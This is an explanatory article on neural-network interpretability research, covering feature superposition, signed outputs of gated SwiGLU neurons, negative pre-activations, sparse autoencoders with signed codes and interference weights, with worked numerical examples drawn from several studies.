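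### A hundred directions in a plane

Roe and Goldstein fitted 100 features into two dimensions without a ReLU. They chose their loss partly because cross-entropy also uses only the probability of the correct class. But that probability depends on the scores of all the other classes, whereas their loss ignored the other outputs.

Their task did include interference. The target feature had a strength between 0 and 1, and each of the other 99 could be active at a strength of up to 0.1. In the run where the network identified 31 features correctly, more than 99% of inputs had at least one other active feature. With sparser data, the network easily identified more than 50 features.

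Roe and Goldstein traced the wrong answers to neighbouring directions that were slightly longer than the target direction. If 100 directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 3.6° apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.998, so a neighbour only 0.2% longer than the target gives a larger output than the target does.

One of the commenters who found the task too easy had seen the same thing in experiments with a similar loss at Apollo Research, an AI safety group. Cross-entropy makes the task harder again. With 100 evenly spaced directions of equal length, the correct feature always has the highest score, but its neighbours score only 0.2% less. The correct score has to be about 2,500 to lead them by 5. Weak features would still be hard to tell apart, because a feature with a strength of 0.1 would lead by only 0.5.

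Softmax can therefore separate many features in a plane without a ReLU if the weights are large enough. Near neighbours, which have positive overlap, limit this separation. Features on the far side of the circle have scores near −2,500 and add almost nothing to the loss.

### Neurons whose outputs take either sign

Most recent open language models use gated neurons. The most common kind, SwiGLU, is a standard component of models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

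Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain how these neurons work. A SwiGLU neuron computes two readouts from its input, a gate readout g and a linear readout u. Its output is

SiLU(g) · u

The network multiplies the neuron's output direction by this number and adds the result to the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to.

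| Gate readout g | Linear readout u | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.76 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.27 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| −5 | 1 | −0.03 |

When the gate is open (g is positive), the output has the same sign as u, so the neuron can add its output direction to the residual stream or subtract it. A closed gate gives a small output of the opposite sign to u.

Positive interference on the gate does more harm than negative interference. If g should be 0 and u is 1, interference of +0.5 on the gate gives an output of 0.31, while −0.5 gives −0.19. On the linear readout, interference does the same amount of harm whether it is positive or negative. With g at 2, interference of 0.5 in either direction changes the output by 0.88. A firmly closed gate suppresses interference of both signs on the linear readout, so with g at −5 the same interference changes the output by less than 0.02.

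Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of its output. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the output is roughly

gu = [(g + u)² − (g − u)²] / 4

A gated neuron's output is most positive for inputs along the sum of the gate and linear input directions, and most negative for inputs along the gate direction minus the linear one. These two directions are roughly perpendicular in trained models, so the two features read from different directions. They write in exactly opposite directions and can never both be active on the same token.

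On the output side, this is an antipodal pair whose members are never active together. Any gated neuron has this structure, whatever the loss, so it is not evidence that training favors opposite directions.

### What negative values do in trained models

GELU and SiLU return only small values for negative readouts, but trained models use those values. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* by setting negative gate readouts to zero in a few neurons of each layer, choosing those whose readouts were furthest from a normal distribution. SiLU returns zero for an input of zero, so these gates then behave like ReLUs.

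Changing 2% of the neurons doubled perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In Qwen3 8B, it took 5%. Changing random sets of the same size did much less harm. To match the effect of changing 1%, Kong and colleagues had to change between 20% and 50% of the neurons with the most normal distributions, depending on the model.

The two changes also damaged different abilities. The change to 1% of neurons greatly lowered scores on two grammar tests, while the matched change to many more neurons left grammar largely intact. On eight tests of other abilities, Llama's error rate rose by about 4 percentage points after the change to 1% of neurons and by about 11 after the matched change.

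Negative readouts can carry information in a GELU neuron. Kong and colleagues studied one neuron in Pythia 1.4B, an older model with ordinary GELU neurons, and looked for the pairs of similar inputs that it separated most. In eight of the top ten pairs, both readouts were negative, but by different amounts. The pairs mostly involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". A later layer can still tell such readouts apart because GELU returns −0.17 for a readout of −0.75 and −0.004 for a readout of −3, whereas ReLU would return zero for both.

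Negative values can also add up to a large effect. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) found that 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a typical token across ten gated language models. Each closed gate lets through a small amount with the sign reversed. If a neuron's output and linear input directions are roughly aligned, a closed gate makes it subtract a little of what it reads.

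In the middle layers, between 53% and 91% of neurons were at least slightly aligned in this way. A layer of gated neurons therefore removed, on average, between 15% and 46% of a direction that an earlier layer had added. The effect varied widely, and the layer instead amplified between a fifth and a third of directions.

This shrinking does not seem to filter out interference. The layers reduced the previous layer's contribution slightly less at the same token than at a different token. A filter that shrinks most directions would weaken the signal along with the interference.

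Dam and Gopalakrishnan also tested whether a model trained without negative values would be worse, which removing them from a finished model does not show. They gradually removed the negative part of the gate function from Qwen2.5-0.5B while training it further. Its loss ended at 2.888, compared with 2.723 for a copy that kept the negative part, though the gap was still narrowing. Models with 51 million parameters, trained from scratch, had almost the same loss without the negative part (3.439) as with it (3.441), though this experiment could have missed a difference of less than about 0.01.

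Trained models therefore rely on negative values, but it is unclear whether they need them. A network trained with ReLU gates from the start may learn to make the same distinctions with positive readouts.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) found in *The Signs Were Always There* that signs also carry much of the information in the residual stream. They replaced every number in the final hidden layer with its sign, 1 or −1. Across four models, this preserved 56% to 94% of the accuracy of the top five predictions, while shuffling the signs reduced that accuracy to zero.

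This result is weak evidence about interference, however. The signs of a long list of normally distributed numbers centred on zero have a cosine of 0.80 with the numbers themselves, so the signs should preserve much of the information in any case. The test also treats positive and negative numbers alike.

### Word pairs that share neurons

The evidence so far concerns outputs and neurons, but interference occurs between features. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for features in seven Pythia models.

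For rare, independent features with density p, alternating interference (only one feature present) is proportional to p, as is the benefit of storing a feature. Simultaneous interference (both present) is proportional to p². Gurnee and colleagues concluded that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether features share dimensions, because it makes up a smaller share of the total interference as features become rarer.

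Specific word sequences are an extreme case. A token that completes "social security" cannot also complete "prime factors", so these two features never interfere simultaneously. Such sequences also far outnumber neurons, which makes them good candidates for superposition.

Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that responded to 21 two-word phrases but not to either word in other combinations. Many neurons separated a phrase from those other combinations almost perfectly, but in a larger sample of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. For "social security", they found three such neurons in one layer. Each responded to other phrases too, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

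The sum detects "social security" because other phrases rarely activate all three neurons strongly. Suppose each neuron outputs 1 for "social security", and other phrases activate only one of the three, at up to 2. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for other phrases, so a threshold between 2 and 3 removes the interference.

This interference is positive, so the example does not show features avoiding positive interference. It can be harmless here because a phrase is either present or absent. If two features never occur together, have strength 1 whenever present and overlap by +0.5, then doubling one feature's readout and subtracting 1 gives exactly 1 when that feature is present and 0 when only the other is. As in the pentagon, the same bias would distort the readout of a feature whose strength varied.

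The weights fit this explanation. Neurons in the first quarter of the layers had larger input weights and more negative biases than those elsewhere, as expected if they use thresholds to remove positive interference. Gurnee and colleagues measured the responses, weights and biases directly, but inferred the purpose of the biases from idealized models. They also warn that this kind of search gives limited evidence about what the network uses, so later layers may not add up these three neurons.

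### Opposite entries in learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from a network's activations, so researchers don't need to know in advance which features to look for. It describes each activation x with a code z, a list of numbers that are mostly zero, and rebuilds x by adding up the dictionary directions, each multiplied by its number in the code. Most versions allow no negative numbers in the code, so they build in the assumption that feature strengths are never negative.

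Suppose a concept has two ends, such as male and female, and the network represents it as αd, where d is a direction and α is positive for one end and negative for the other. An entry for d can describe only positive values of α. The dictionary needs a second entry for −d, with

z₁ = ReLU(α) and z₂ = ReLU(−α)

These are the same two terms that add up to the absolute value, and subtracting the second from the first gives α. The entries form a mutually exclusive antipodal pair, so the split causes no error.

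A single entry could cover both ends if the dictionary also had a constant offset. With an offset of −d, code numbers from 0 to 2 would represent α from −1 to 1. But a text unrelated to gender would then have a code number of 1, so the entry would be active almost all the time and the code would no longer be sparse.

*AbsTopK* removes the need for two entries by allowing negative numbers in the code. The common TopK method keeps the k largest readouts and sets the rest, and any negative ones, to zero. AbsTopK keeps the k readouts with the largest absolute values, including their signs. In sentence pairs that differed only in the words "man" and "woman", one entry was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Across four language models, AbsTopK also reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK at most levels of sparsity.

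Better reconstruction does not prove that the underlying features take both positive and negative values. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that allowing both signs effectively doubles the dictionary's capacity without adding parameters. Yet in its tests on language and vision activations, AbsTopK reconstructed less accurately than TopK, perhaps because of differences in training.

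The asymmetry suggests that signed codes may have a disadvantage, because they can keep negative interference as if it were a real signal. In a dictionary with three unit-length directions 120° apart in a plane, an activation equal to the first direction gives readouts of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With k = 2, TopK keeps the 1 and sets both negative readouts to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. AbsTopK keeps the 1 and one of the −0.5s, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Training could reduce this problem by adjusting the directions used to read the code.

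A signed entry is also hard to interpret because it might represent one concept with two ends, or two unrelated features that the network stored in opposite directions because they rarely occur together. The geometry is the same in both cases, so researchers can distinguish them only by examining the texts at each end. The "man" and "woman" example is convincing because the two words are closely related, but it is a single selected case.

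*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders whose code entries can be positive or negative. Readouts that don't pass a learned threshold on either side become zero. This removes small interference of both signs, while strong negative interference can still appear in the code.

Shabalin and Piotrowski provide evidence that ordinary dictionaries do use separate entries for opposite signs. They examined 13 public transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a neuron layer's output from its input. Many entries closely matched a single neuron in both the direction they read and the direction they wrote. In the late layers, such entries made up about half of all activity.

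In a transcoder with 262,000 entries for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a matched neuron typically had two entries, one for each sign of its output, and occasionally had an extra copy. This is direct evidence of splitting in a trained language model. But the opposite output directions come from the gated neurons, so the result does not show that the model places unrelated features opposite each other to avoid interference.

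### Robustness and positive overlap

Evidence that training favors negative overlap between features still comes largely from toy models. Gorton and Lewis found in 2025 that adversarial training, which trains a network partly on inputs with small changes chosen to increase its error, reduces superposition. Elimadi, who treats positive overlap as the harmful kind, used a toy model to study why.

His adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones. He then multiplied the strengths of 30 of the 100 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weakened features at all four densities he tested. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two lower densities.

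Elimadi partly attributes this to interference, because the dropped features had higher total overlap with the others than the kept features. But he counted a feature as dropped only if its direction was shorter than 0.01, and scaled all directions to length 1 before measuring overlap. A direction that short causes almost no interference in the actual network. Its positive overlap could be left over from training after the network had stopped representing the feature.

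The size of the changes may be enough to explain the result. Each change was a tenth as long as the average input. At a density of 0.1, that made it roughly 0.9 long, while a weak feature's strength never exceeded 0.2. A change could therefore easily hide a weak feature or create a false one, whatever the sign of its overlaps. Elimadi notes that the results come only from toy models and suggests using sparse autoencoders to test the idea in real networks.

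### Interference weights

Overlapping features also create unwanted connections between layers. If a network connects feature A to an output and feature B's direction overlaps with A's, B affects that output too. In their note for Anthropic, Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights. Under one of their definitions, a connection is real if removing it makes the loss worse, and an interference weight otherwise.

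One of their toy models had two sets of 100 features, and the two features active at any time always came from the same set. Connections between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative, as the asymmetry predicts for features that never occur together.

Two features stored in opposite directions can also share a useful weight. Suppose a network has to double each of two features that it stores as h = x₁ − x₂. Multiplying h by 2 and reading it in both directions gives ReLU(2h) and ReLU(−2h). When only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. A single weight of 2 replaces two separate weights of 2, so researchers can't always divide a network's weights into a sum of parts that each have one function.

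The evidence from real language models is indirect. In an earlier study, Anthropic researchers plotted the connections from learned features to output tokens in a small one-layer language model. A feature for Hebrew text had strong positive connections to some tokens and a broad spread of weaker ones. Some connections matched across two separately trained models, while others seemed unrelated.

Olah and colleagues reproduced both patterns in a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, where they could check which connections lowered the loss. The real connections were positive in both training runs, while the interference weights varied independently between runs. They inferred that the language model probably has interference weights too, but had low confidence in all the note's claims.

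Size alone doesn't identify interference weights. For a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text, the apparently real and unwanted connections overlapped in size. Their signs might help, because softmax penalizes raising a wrong token's score more than it rewards lowering it, so large positive interference weights should be rarer than large negative ones.

One could test this by training two language models from different random starting weights and examining the connections that differ between them. Adding the same number to every token's score does not change the softmax probabilities, so one should first subtract each feature's average connection to all tokens. If training limits positive interference, the remaining weights should extend further below zero than above it.
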